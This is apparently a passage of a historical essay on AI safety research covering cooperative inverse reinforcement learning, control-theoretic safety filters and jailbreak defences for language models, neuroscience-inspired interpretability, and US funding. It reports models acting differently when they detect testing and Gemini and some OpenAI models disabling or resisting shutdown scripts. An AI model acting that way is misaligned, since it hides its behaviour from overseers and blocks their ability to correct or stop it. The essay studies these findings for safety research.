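The human gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10. Choosing one of each is better when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554. A human acting alone would choose it only when θ is exactly 0.5. Behaving like an expert may therefore not be the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects expert behaviour.

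Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person is at least roughly optimal, whereas Kalman's analysis included conditions that a control rule must meet to be optimal for some cost function of the standard kind. A small human mistake can therefore lead the robot to make a much larger one. Suppose θ = 0.9 and a tired human accidentally makes two staples, which are worth 1.6 less than two paperclips. A robot that assumes the human is an expert then makes 90 staples worth 9, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 81.

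The robot can allow for human error by assuming that people are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried this in a simulated navigation task and found that the robot did best when it expected a moderate amount of error. It learned nothing when it expected random behaviour, and could not tell many preferences apart if it expected perfection. An algorithm played the human, so the simulations did not test whether real people teach this way.

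Other assumptions are harder to relax. The game assumes that the human has one θ, knows it and never changes it, and that the robot's list of possible values for θ includes the true one. Calculating the best joint strategy also assumes that both players can agree on it in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality". *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) used models from cognitive science to make the human more realistic. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues found a much faster way to solve the game that also works when the human is not fully rational, provided someone specifies how the human departs from rationality.

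This work stayed close to the purpose of Russell's proposal. It replaced a machine that has a fixed goal with one designed to treat its goal as uncertain, and it gave that idea a definition that others could criticise and extend.

### Keeping a system inside a safe set

Jaime Fisac, one of Malik's co-authors, later helped bring a different part of control theory into AI safety. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, introduce it with a car that approaches a traffic jam at high speed. Accelerating would not cause a collision straight away, but a few moments later no amount of braking could prevent one. Checking that the car has not hit anything yet is therefore not enough. A control theorist looks for a set of states that the car can always stay within. The set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it stays in it for ever, and in this tradition a system is safe if it has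 such a set and starts in it.

A *control barrier function* is a common tool for enforcing this. It assigns a number *h* to every state, positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In every safe state, at least one available action must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that is zero when *h* is zero. The simplest choice is a constant times *h*. The condition lets *h* fall quickly when the system is far from the edge and slowly when it is near. At the edge, *h* may not fall at all.

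Take a vehicle driving towards a wall, and let *h* be the distance left, less any gap the engineer wants to keep. If the vehicle's speed is *v*, then dh/dt = −v. With a constant of 0.5 per second, the condition becomes −v ≥ −0.5h, or

v ≤ 0.5h

At 10 metres from the wall, the vehicle may travel at most 5 metres per second. A *safety filter* built on this rule leaves a driver's request for 3 unchanged and reduces a request for 7 to 5. A driver who always goes as fast as the rule allows will be 3.7 metres from the wall after two seconds and 1.4 metres after four, and will never reach it.

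The rule also works only if the car can brake hard enough. Following it from 10 metres requires slowing at 2.5 metres per second squared, which any car can do. At 100 metres it would permit a speed of 50 metres per second and then require slowing at 25 metres per second squared, far more than ordinary tyres can provide. An engineer would have to limit the speed further or include the braking in the model.

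The vehicle example works because it has a state (the distance), a model of how the state changes (it shrinks at speed *v*) and a boundary between safe and unsafe (the wall). A language model has none of these in the form the proof needs.

A language model's internal state is, if anything, easier to read than a car's, since a program can record every number in the network. But the harm happens to a reader or on a computer the model is operating, and the network contains only what the model has picked up about them. The network's calculations follow known rules, but the next state also depends on which word the software randomly draws and on what the user types in reply, which nobody has an equation to predict.

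The boundary is the hardest part. A robot's distance from a wall can be measured in metres, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a sentence is from being harmful, and a recipe that is fine for one person may kill someone with an allergy. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, acknowledges that safety is less well defined for chatbots than for robots and depends on the context.

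### Two proposals for generative AI

Bajcsy and Fisac argued that control theory could be extended to chatbots anyway. They separate what people value, which a system should pursue as well as it can, from what people need, which it must never violate. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help with cooking. Telling the child to fetch a bowl does no immediate harm, but a metal bowl could start a fire if the next step is to microwave it. A safe chatbot would specify a microwave-safe bowl at the start, just as a safe car brakes before it reaches the traffic.

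In their framework the state includes the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal representation of the conversation. The AI can't observe the first two directly, so the analysis uses only the third. It marks some internal states as failures and imagines a game in which the AI tries to avoid them while an adversary chooses the worst things the person might plausibly do. The margin function ℓ(z) gives the distance of an internal state *z* from failure. The value of a starting state is

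V(z₀) = max over AI strategies, min over human strategies, of the smallest ℓ(z) ever reached

If V is zero or more, the AI can stay safe whatever the person does within the allowed range. A filter could then let the chatbot's outputs through unchanged until the next one would make V negative, and replace that output with a safer one.

Fisac had thus worked with two opposite models of the human. In the cooperative game the human is a partner who tries to teach, while in the safety game the calculation treats the human as an opponent. The safety game has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know how likely each human action is. But if the range of actions it allows for is too wide, the chatbot can hardly do anything, and if the range is too narrow, the guarantee doesn't cover what people really do.

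Bajcsy and Fisac prove that a filtered system which starts in a safe state will never enter a failure state, as long as the monitor is accurate and people stay within the range. A failure state here is one that the AI itself would recognise as a possible failure. They admit that a chatbot might insult someone and never detect the hurt. To show that such recognition is possible, they give a single favourable example, in which GPT-4 read a conversation where a chatbot talks a child through making popcorn and pointed out that the bowl might not be suitable for a microwave. For the foreseeable future, they expect the approach to give only statistical assurance, which could still miss a very rare catastrophe.

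In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argued more broadly that formal control theory should be central to alignment. According to Perrier, alignment research consists largely of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and nobody has a clear account of how different safeguards interact. Perrier proposed a stack of ten layers, running from computer hardware through training and behaviour to law and society. Researchers would describe each layer in terms of control theory and work out how a change in one affects the others.

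A toy model links two of the layers. In training, the model's weights *w* change by a chosen correction *u* plus noise, and its behaviour *y*, perhaps a toxicity score, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ
yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ

Textbook methods give the best correction exactly, but the equations assume that toxicity changes linearly with each weight and that the slopes *c* are known. One version of the cost function also penalises distance from a set of desired weights *w*\*, but anyone who knew those weights would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

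Perrier answers several such objections. One is that language models are too large and nonlinear. Perrier replies that control theorists have methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still provide useful bounds. Another is that a machine will exploit any formal objective. Perrier replies that this problem affects all optimisation and that engineers can use "robust" methods to plan for the worst case. These are fair points about control theory in general, but a worst-case method requires a description of what might go wrong, and Perrier does not supply one for a real language model. A single worked case would make the argument more persuasive.

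### Barrier functions and reachability in language models

Experiments since then show how much of the guarantee holds in practice. The most rigorous one, in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), greatly simplifies the language model. It simulates a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with just two tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token is a point on a circle, and toxicity depends on the angle between the second token and a fixed "safe" direction. A controller nudges the first token to influence the second.

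An ordinary barrier function allows the system to come arbitrarily close to the toxicity limit, so Singh and colleagues designed a filter to keep it at least 0.1 away, on a scale where the limit is 0 and the safest possible value is 0.5. Over 150 trials, the median closest approach was 0.340 with the new filter and 0.080 with the ordinary one. Neither filter let toxicity cross the limit, but the new one broke its own 0.1 margin in 1.3 percent of trials, probably because the proof assumes that the controller acts continuously and a computer acts in steps. The researchers say their guarantees apply to this mathematical model and its toxicity score, not to any deployed language model.

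In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) worked with real language models and had to learn the boundary from examples. They collected harmful and harmless answers, recorded the model's internal activations at each word, and trained a small network *b* to give positive values for activations from harmless answers. They labelled every word of a harmful answer unsafe, including words that were harmless in themselves. When *b* turns negative as the model writes, the method makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies the barrier condition.

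Nine kinds of attack meant to elicit harmful answers from a model called Ministral-8B succeeded 51.19 percent of the time without the method and 0.83 percent with it. The method's training data included all nine, though with different harmful requests. A tenth attack, which adapts to the defence and was not in the training data, succeeded 74 percent of the time without the method and 19.6 percent with it. On Gemma-2-9B, the method reduced the tenth attack's success rate only from 70 to 53 percent, and the result varied widely between runs.

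The constant, which was 0.5 per second for the vehicle, is adjustable here. Outside the safe set, *b* is negative, so a larger constant forces a faster return to it. On the small Qwen2-1.5B model, raising the constant from 0.01 to 1 stopped all nine standard attacks. It also increased refusals of harmless questions from 29 to 77 percent and cut the score on a general-knowledge test from 56 to 38 percent.

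These results are useful, but they owe less to the proof than the method's name suggests. The method assumes that the controller can move the activations in any direction, like a car that could move sideways, and it updates its description of how they move at every word. Under that assumption, the theorem guarantees that the activations will stay in, or return towards, the region where *b* is positive. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that whether the text is harmless depends on how well *b* learned to distinguish harmless from harmful text. Control theory did help to determine the size and direction of each correction. When they used the same network only to decide when to apply a fixed correction, many more attacks succeeded.

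In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) tested Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal under their supervision. They avoided having to define harmful text by choosing tasks with a measurable boundary. In one task, a language model reads a written description of the scene and steers a simulated vehicle between obstacles by picking left, right or straight on. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or the edge of the road. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, by trial and error to estimate the largest margin it could still keep and to choose the action that would keep it.

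This model reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs, compared with 85.2 percent for a controller with direct access to the true positions and 39.5 percent for GPT-5 with minimum reasoning and no training for the task. Newer models with more time to reason might do much better than GPT-5 did, so the controller is a better benchmark for the method. The trained model was overconfident, and correctly identified only 56 percent of the actions from which it would fail to recover.

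In a second task, the model had to bring a shopping cart's total under a $50 budget before checkout. It succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o. The untrained Llama model succeeded with five. Eight cases are too few to rank the methods.

The driving task shows a weakness in ordinary safeguards for language models, which mostly detect a bad output and refuse to continue. Pandya and colleagues built a safeguard of this kind that stopped the simulation when it detected danger. It had the fewest crashes but reached the goal no more often than an unprotected model, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a separate recovery strategy hardly helped, because the safeguard recognised danger only one step ahead.

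In another version, the model advised a simulated driver, played by a second language model. Pandya and colleagues told the adviser the correct manoeuvre, so it only had to phrase the advice. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, training raised the success rate from 42.9 to 53.3 percent. In one example, the adviser stressed the danger and wrote its instruction in capital letters. Such urgency is harmless when the danger is real, but Bajcsy and Fisac had warned that others could use the same techniques to build systems that manipulate people.

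### What each field gained

Control theorists gained a larger audience and grants from the National Science Foundation. Most researchers in the foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme came from control theory, formal methods or the study of machines run by software, according to the workshop report *Science of Safe AI*. They could take part without changing their definition of safety. The workshop's list of meanings of "safety" began with conditions on a system's state, such as a drone not hitting the ceiling. The report also argues that safety is a good subject for publicly funded academics because industry neglects it as hard to make money from. That may be true, but the people making the argument stood to benefit from such funding.

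Control theorists had studied safe sets for decades, and much of their work on robots would surely have continued under another name. But it would be unfair to call all of it relabelling. Cameras and learned controllers had begun to undermine the field's proofs, so it needed new methods whether or not anyone worried about advanced AI. Bajcsy and Fisac also hoped that language models would give them better predictions of human behaviour than the crude ones they had been using. The experiments on chatbots are a real change of subject, and interest in AI safety is the obvious explanation.

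Control theory gave safety researchers some useful distinctions, most importantly between a goal to pursue and a limit never to cross. It also gave them a reason to ask what a system should do after it detects danger, and a way to state exactly which assumptions a guarantee depends on. Researchers do not yet have a guarantee for a deployed language model, because they would mostly be guessing at assumptions that an engineer can check for a car.

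The experiments also do not test the problem that worried Bostrom, a machine that behaves well only while people can stop it. Tran and colleagues tested their method against attacks from users, and the models themselves were not trying to hide anything. A monitor trained on examples of harmful answers has no examples of plans that people have failed to detect.

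## Neuroscience as a model for interpretability and a source of safety proposals, from 2017

If a machine behaved well only while people could stop it, its real plan would have to be represented somewhere, and the obvious place to look is inside its neural network. Interpretability is research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it gives the outputs it does. Neuroscientists had been working on a similar problem for decades, since brains also consist of huge numbers of connected units that nobody arranged to be easy to understand. Safety researchers borrowed their methods, and some neuroscientists later proposed brain research as a way to make AI safe.

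### Borrowed methods

In March 2020 Chris Olah, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, and colleagues at OpenAI published the first "Circuits" article, about the image classifier InceptionV1. They compared their project to early microscopy and proposed to study the network one neuron and one connection at a time. An artificial neuron is a number that the network calculates from other numbers, each multiplied by a learned weight. Most of what they and their successors did has a counterpart in brain research.

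| In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|
| Single-cell recording: show an animal many stimuli and note when one neuron fires | Show the network many inputs and note when one neuron is active. The Circuits team rotated a curve in small steps and plotted how "curve detectors" responded. |
| Lesions: destroy some tissue and see which ability goes | Ablation: switch off one component and see what the network can no longer do |
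| Stimulation: drive neurons with current or light and watch the behaviour | Patching and steering: overwrite part of the network's activity, or add a chosen pattern to it, and watch the output |
| Wiring diagrams: trace which neurons connect to which | Read the weights. One car detector in InceptionV1 responds to windows in the upper part of its view and wheels in the lower part. |

Olah and several colleagues then moved to Anthropic and turned from images to language. A language model can continue the sequence ABABA with B even if those tokens never appeared together in its training data. In 2022 the Anthropic team traced this ability to *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and here two of them work together.

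1. An early head leaves a note at every position *i* of the token just before it, tᵢ₋₁.
2. A later head, working at position *n*, searches for earlier positions *j* whose note matches the current token, so that tⱼ₋₁ = tₙ.
3. The later head reads the token at those positions, tⱼ, and makes the model more likely to produce it next.

The last token in ABABA is A. The notes at positions 2 and 4 contain A, and both positions hold B, so the model predicts B. The model would use the same rule to complete an unusual surname the second time it appeared in a document.

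To check this, the team recorded where the heads attended in repeated random sequences. They also removed induction heads from small models, which greatly reduced the models' ability to use earlier text. For large models, their evidence was mostly correlational. A stricter critic could ask for an account of the whole path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that this would include how the model recognises ABABA as a repeating pattern, and how it gets from attending to an earlier B to predicting another.

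By March 2025 Anthropic's researchers were tracing longer paths in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and called their report *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram showed activity for "Dallas" leading to activity for "Texas", which combined with activity for "capital" to produce "Austin". They tested this path with a stimulation experiment, replacing the "Texas" activity with activity for "California", and the model answered "Sacramento", as predicted. They reported, however, that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

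### The microprocessor test

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording had warned about such methods in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They took a simulation of the MOS 6502, a simple chip from 1970s home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours. They then applied the standard tools of neuroscience to it, including "lesioning" each of its 3,510 transistors in turn. Somewhat under half of these lesions made no difference to any game, a similar number stopped all three, and some stopped only one.

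A transistor helps with some elementary operation that one game needs and another doesn't, but a careless neuroscientist might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong. Recordings were also misleading, because the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the last dot on the screen. The analyses found real structure in the data, but none of them revealed what an engineering student learns about the chip, such as how it fetches an instruction or adds two numbers.

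The usual reply is that an artificial network is far easier to study than a brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists the advantages. Researchers can see every weight and activation, without noise, for any input. They can rerun the network with one change, copy activations from one run to another, and delete or swap whole layers. Neuroscientists can record nearly every neuron only in very small animals, such as the worm *C. elegans* and the zebrafish.

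This reply misses part of the point, because Jonas and Kording had complete records as well. They could see every transistor at every moment, rerun the games and break whatever they liked, and the tools still failed. They lacked a way to tell a true explanation from a plausible one. The better interpretability studies try to supply one. The Circuits team, for example, used a test that a theory about Donkey Kong transistors would have failed. They wrote the weights for a set of curve detectors by hand, following their own theory of how the originals worked, and substituted them for the originals in the network.

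Artificial networks may also be harder to interpret than brains in one respect. Mineault and colleagues note some evidence that artificial networks pack information more densely, whereas neurons with similar functions in a brain often sit close together.

### An adjective and a community

Olah called this approach *mechanistic* interpretability. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classifier's decision and which researchers were coming to distrust. The approach was new in work on images but much less so in work on language, where researchers had been examining single neurons, attention patterns and internal representations since about 2016. These researchers had their own workshop from 2018, which soon became one of the most popular at the main natural language processing conferences, and a conference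 track from 2020.

The newcomers turned to language in 2021 with little contact with these people. Many came from outside language research or outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that understanding AI might reduce an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums, on chat servers and at invitation-only workshops. Established researchers complained on social media that the newcomers kept reinventing known tools. One example is activation patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited it to a paper from that year, though two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He classed the technique as mechanistic interpretability but put the paper in a different category.

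Newcomers who skipped the older field's literature could fail to credit it and also repeat some embarrassing mistakes it had already corrected. Researchers in that field had trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical information from a network's activity. They then found that, without proper controls, many probes seemed to extract more from random representations than from trained ones. Jonas and Kording had warned about this kind of error.

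By 2024 Saphra and Wiegreffe could distinguish four uses of "mechanistic". Strictly, it meant explaining a network by the causal steps inside it. More loosely, it covered any study of a model's internals. It could also mean work by members of the new community, whatever their methods, or simply all interpretability research. They thought the last use had spread because the label brought rewards: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." (The pizza was at student societies that discussed existential risk over meals.)

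The rewards included millions of dollars in grants from charities connected with effective altruism. One of the main machine-learning conferences held a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024, and a series of regional meetings began in New England. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in September 2025, said the field had grown from "a handful of researchers" to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several non-profits, as well as from Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, King's College London and Imperial College, a range of institutions that MIRI had never assembled.

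Neuroscience supplied this research with methods and metaphors but few of its jobs, journals or reviewers. Scientific standing came from machine learning and, more grudgingly, from natural language processing. Saphra told the publication Transformer that academics had long viewed the safety community with the suspicion people feel towards someone trying to convert them. Many academics adopted the community's vocabulary anyway.

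### Google DeepMind changes course

Neurons in a language model are hard to read because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is *superposition*: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many concepts. From 2023 the favoured remedy was the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It takes the model's activity *x*, a long list of numbers, and calculates a still longer list of features *f*, from which it rebuilds an approximation x̂:

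f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second pushes most features to zero, in the hope that the few left active will each represent something a person can name. Raising λ gives fewer active features but a less accurate copy of *x*.

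Autoencoders' readable copies of a network's activity were not very accurate. In 2024, OpenAI researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one point in the network with a large autoencoder's approximation. The model then performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would focus on problems more directly relevant to safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains the decision at length. The team had judged its progress by the trade-off between error and sparsity, but nobody knew what a given error meant. After the first six months, the team had learned little about whether autoencoders could do what it wanted.

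Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Using autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model also gave poor results. However, autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that are active when the input contains a name the model has learned facts about.

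The team's main example came from Anthropic's usual alignment tests, in which the rate of misbehaviour fell to 0 percent for a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had also become better at detecting that it was being tested. Researchers used the difference in the model's activity between two contrasting prompts to define a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent. Despite the effort put into developing them, autoencoders did no better than this one pair of prompts.

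This is the closest anyone in this history has come to testing for Bostrom's machine that behaves well only while people can stop it. The number needs careful interpretation, because subtracting the direction might have directly caused some misbehaviour if the direction also contained something related to misconduct. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but thinks it unlikely.

In another case, the team explained a model's behavior by reading its written reasoning, without needing to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of mathematics problems. The team found that the behavior came from confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt said that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Outsiders later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown when given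 the same instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

The Google DeepMind team changed direction deliberately, but its account also describes an earlier drift. The team had taken up autoencoders to make advanced AI safer, then spent months improving a score that nobody had shown to be connected to that aim. Of the methods borrowed from neuroscience, the team gave up on the complete wiring diagram but kept recording and stimulation, which had been producing most of the useful results.

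Nanda had already told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Dan Hendrycks had deliberately left interpretability out of his 2021 list of safety problems. According to Transformer, he had also called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers around them.

Others objected to the retreat. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody can predict the use of a major discovery, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. A defender of the team answered that nearly all progress is incremental. Google DeepMind concedes that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. Within a week a rival post, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, took up the abandoned goal. Another forum post, *the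 pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and that if they must beat less demanding methods on every practical task, the ones that survive will be those that improve the score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

That is a good objection, because Sonnet's test scores had also looked excellent until someone examined the model's activity. But it doesn't show that complete understanding is achievable. *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody had yet explained. Current language models have many billions. Optimists can treat the small models as a place to start, while pessimists can ask why they were still unexplained after nearly six years.

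The retreat was also only partial. Three weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of autoencoders and related tools for its open models. The disagreement continued in 2026, mostly over how to divide researchers' time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for tying each project to a measurable task relevant to safety. Wiring diagrams of a model can still meet that standard if they help with such a task.

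### Brain research as safety research

Mineault and colleagues, who are mostly neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, proposed using neuroscience to help make AI safe. Mineault works for the Amaranth Foundation, which funds brain research. They wrote for neuroscientists who might contribute to AI safety and for safety funders who might pay for neuroscience. They start from the fact that people are the only generally intelligent agents we know. People usually explore without fatal accidents, and they cope with unfamiliar situations and cooperate. If researchers knew how the brain produced these traits, engineers might be able to copy them without also copying human aggression and bias.

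The report evaluates eight proposals.

| Proposal | Claimed route to safety | Cost | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the senses | Vision that strange or hostile images can't fool | 3 to 26 hours of recording to model neurons in one visual area | Existing defences work better |
| Simulate brain and body from recordings | An AI that inherits human caution | New data beyond the roughly 100,000 hours now public | Brain data may not steer a model towards safe behaviour |
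| Simulate the brain cell by cell | Human values come with human wiring | From under $1 billion to $59 trillion for one human wiring diagram | Wiring doesn't show how connections change with learning |
| Model the mind's separate faculties | Parts that engineers can inspect one by one | A new programming language and very large behavioural datasets | Explicit models have worked only on small tasks |
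| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Learning how people reach a judgement as well as what they decide | Tens to hundreds of hours of recording per volunteer | The one test on moral decisions found no benefit |
| Train AI in the order of evolution | Shared instincts, as between people and dogs | No estimate; a new simulation platform | Someone has to know the right stages |
| Infer the brain's goals | Drives that fade once satisfied | No estimate; new recordings and benchmarks | Very different goals fit the data equally well |
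| Use neuroscience methods on AI | Finding and repairing faults inside models | No estimate; mostly software | Many of the methods deal with noise and missing data, which AI researchers don't have |

Mineault and colleagues tested the first proposal in a simulation. Changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can make a classifier fail, and several groups had reported that classifiers resist such attacks better if their internal activity is trained to resemble an animal's. Mineault and colleagues used a small, attack-resistant network as a stand-in for the brain and trained other networks to imitate it. With the smallest dataset, an ordinary network got 45 percent of attacked examples right and an imitator got 62 percent. A network trained directly on attacked examples, the standard defence, got 68 percent. Combining the two methods added at most 1 percentage point. They point out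 that most earlier studies had compared brain-trained networks only with undefended ones, which makes the method look better than it is.

The enormous range in the third row depends on whether software can trace neurons without human correction. To map a brain today, a laboratory cuts it into very thin slices, photographs them with electron microscopes and uses software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the tracing, which took 33 person-years for an adult fruit fly and might take 300,000 to a million for a mouse. Extrapolating to a human brain gives a total cost of $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The low estimate relies on "barcodes", combinations of proteins that would give each neuron its own colour code, so that software could detect tracing errors. With barcodes, a mouse brain might cost $7 million after $10 million of equipment. That assumes barcodes remove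 the need for human correction, which nobody had yet shown. One of the report's co-authors works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops the barcodes.

Simulating a brain takes more than a complete wiring diagram. Biologists published one for the worm C. elegans in 1986, and researchers are still proposing ways to simulate its roughly 300 neurons faithfully. A working simulation of a human brain might also run much faster than a person and share our desire for power. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge these risks and claim only that such a simulation could still be safer than the alternatives.

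Fine-tuning on brain data has to improve on asking people. Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, and one estimate puts the limit for a wide range of other behaviour at 10 bits a second. Surgical implants that decode speech have reached about 13, and brain scanners about 7. Since a questionnaire is far cheaper than surgery or a scanner, brain data would be worth collecting mainly for things people can't or won't report, such as motives. That use matters for safety, but the only test of it so far found nothing.

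Anthony Zador, who wrote the evolution proposal, supports it with a calculation. Suppose the right design lies at the end of *N* yes-or-no choices. A blind search may have to try 2ᴺ possibilities. If someone knows enough intermediate goals to divide the route into *k* equal stages, the search needs at most

k × 2^(N/k)

For N = 20, that is about a million possibilities without intermediate goals and 5 × 2⁴ = 80 with five stages. The arithmetic is right, but the reduction depends entirely on knowing goals that lie on the correct route and recognising them when they are reached. Evolution's route may not supply such goals, since it produced wasps and crocodiles as well as dogs.

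The case for modelling human faculties has become outdated fastest. It relied partly on puzzles that people could solve and AI couldn't, such as the coloured-grid puzzles in ARC, which suggested that people have built-in knowledge that AI lacks. AI models have since become much better at such puzzles. People may still solve them in a safer way, but a gap in scores is now much weaker evidence that they do.

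Several of the proposals would also make AI more capable. Zador lists flexible autonomy among the expected benefits, and autonomy is much of what worries safety researchers. Mineault and colleagues said they preferred methods that would not drastically increase capability. But Hendrycks's stricter rule, that safety research should hardly increase capability at all, would probably exclude at least two of the eight proposals.

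### Byrnes and the innate drives

The proposal to infer the brain's goals overlaps with the work of Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who set out a plan for "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's) in a series of blog posts. As Mineault and colleagues summarise it, Byrnes divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96 percent of the brain and starts with almost no knowledge. The much smaller steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits specified by the genes and supplies the rewards that set the learning subsystem's goals.

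On this view, the adult cortex is far too complicated to search for human values. Researchers should instead identify the few innate drives behind sympathy and fairness, leave out any that nobody wants in a machine, and build the rest into an AI that learns as the cortex does. This requires much less than a complete wiring diagram of the human brain, though nobody has estimated the cost.

Some biological evidence supports the general picture. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it. Its dopamine neurons, which signal reward, become more active when a note comes out better than expected and less active when it comes out worse. So a fixed reward system can work with a standard the animal has learned. Drives for food and water also fade once satisfied. A machine with such drives would stop making paperclips after a reasonable number, unlike the one in Bostrom's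 example.

But the social drives, which Byrnes needs most, are among the least understood. Inferring any goal from brain activity is also hard. Researchers have tried by training artificial networks on different tasks and checking which network best predicts recordings from a brain. On one set of recordings from English speakers listening to podcasts, a network trained to predict the next word did no better than one trained to translate German into English. Scores on a public ranking of vision models by resemblance to brains have barely changed in six years. Byrnes's plan also depends on future AI learning in roughly the way he thinks the brain does. If companies reach AGI by extending language models, they may have no obvious place to install the drives.

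Mineault and colleagues did not evaluate his plan separately, because it overlapped so much with other proposals. They outlined it for neuroscientists who don't follow the safety literature, and called it an accessible introduction to neuroscience for people who work on AI safety. It had reached them through a safety researcher's blog rather than through neuroscience journals.

### What the money was for

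Most of the money for this kind of brain research has been given for reasons other than AI safety. In September 2023, more than a year before *NeuroAI for AI Safety* appeared, the US National Institutes of Health awarded 11 grants totalling $150 million over five years for mapping the wiring of mammalian brains. The agency wanted to understand the brain and its diseases. Funding explicitly for safety has been smaller. The Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit, has employed Byrnes. The Foresight Institute, which Eric Drexler co-founded in 1986 to promote nanotechnology, has offered grants for neurotechnology and brain simulation as contributions to AI safety.

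The programme's promoters criticised their own proposals frankly and published results that counted against them, so it would be harsh to call the whole programme relabelling. But nearly all the work they recommend, from larger recordings to cheaper wiring diagrams, is work neuroscientists already wanted to do, and several promoters were recommending their own specialities. A safety funder who pays for it will mostly speed up neuroscience. Whether that makes AI safer depends on the weakest steps in the table, and few of the recommended projects would test those first.

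Safety was a minor topic when a broader group met in August 2025 to plan the future of research combining neuroscience and AI. The abstract of the resulting report, *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), promises to improve "the scope and efficiency of AI algorithms" and to change how scientists understand the brain, but doesn't mention safety. Among the report's several dozen open questions, one is how to build certifiably safe robots, and another is how knowledge of human biases could help with alignment. Zador took part in both the workshop and the safety report. The participants gave much more attention to energy use, lifelong learning and whether AI needs a body. They treated general intelligence as a goal and suggested that it requires a body.

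## A safety agenda becomes a US federal grant programme, 2022 to 2025

At the start of 2022, private donors still paid for nearly all American research labelled as AI safety. People worried about advanced AI then sought money from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in two ways. Some campaigned publicly for NSF to make AI safety a topic in an existing programme, and got a workshop but no grants. Others successfully negotiated with NSF for a new programme. When the call for proposals came out in February 2023, Dan Hendrycks said the negotiations had taken a year, so the two efforts must have overlapped for most of 2022.

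### The campaign and its critics

NSF's Convergence Accelerator funded teams from several disciplines to work on practical problems, and it asked researchers to suggest the topics. In January 2022 Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist, urged an AI safety mailing list to respond to the request for 2023 topics. By her account, NSF chose disinformation as a topic for 2021 because a large group had sent in coordinated replies a couple of years earlier. That choice led to $9 million in grants, some of it for her own research. She thought that even a failed attempt might make NSF's programme managers more willing to take AI safety seriously. Murphy (2022) reproduced her email in a forum post, *Action*, and asked for volunteers.

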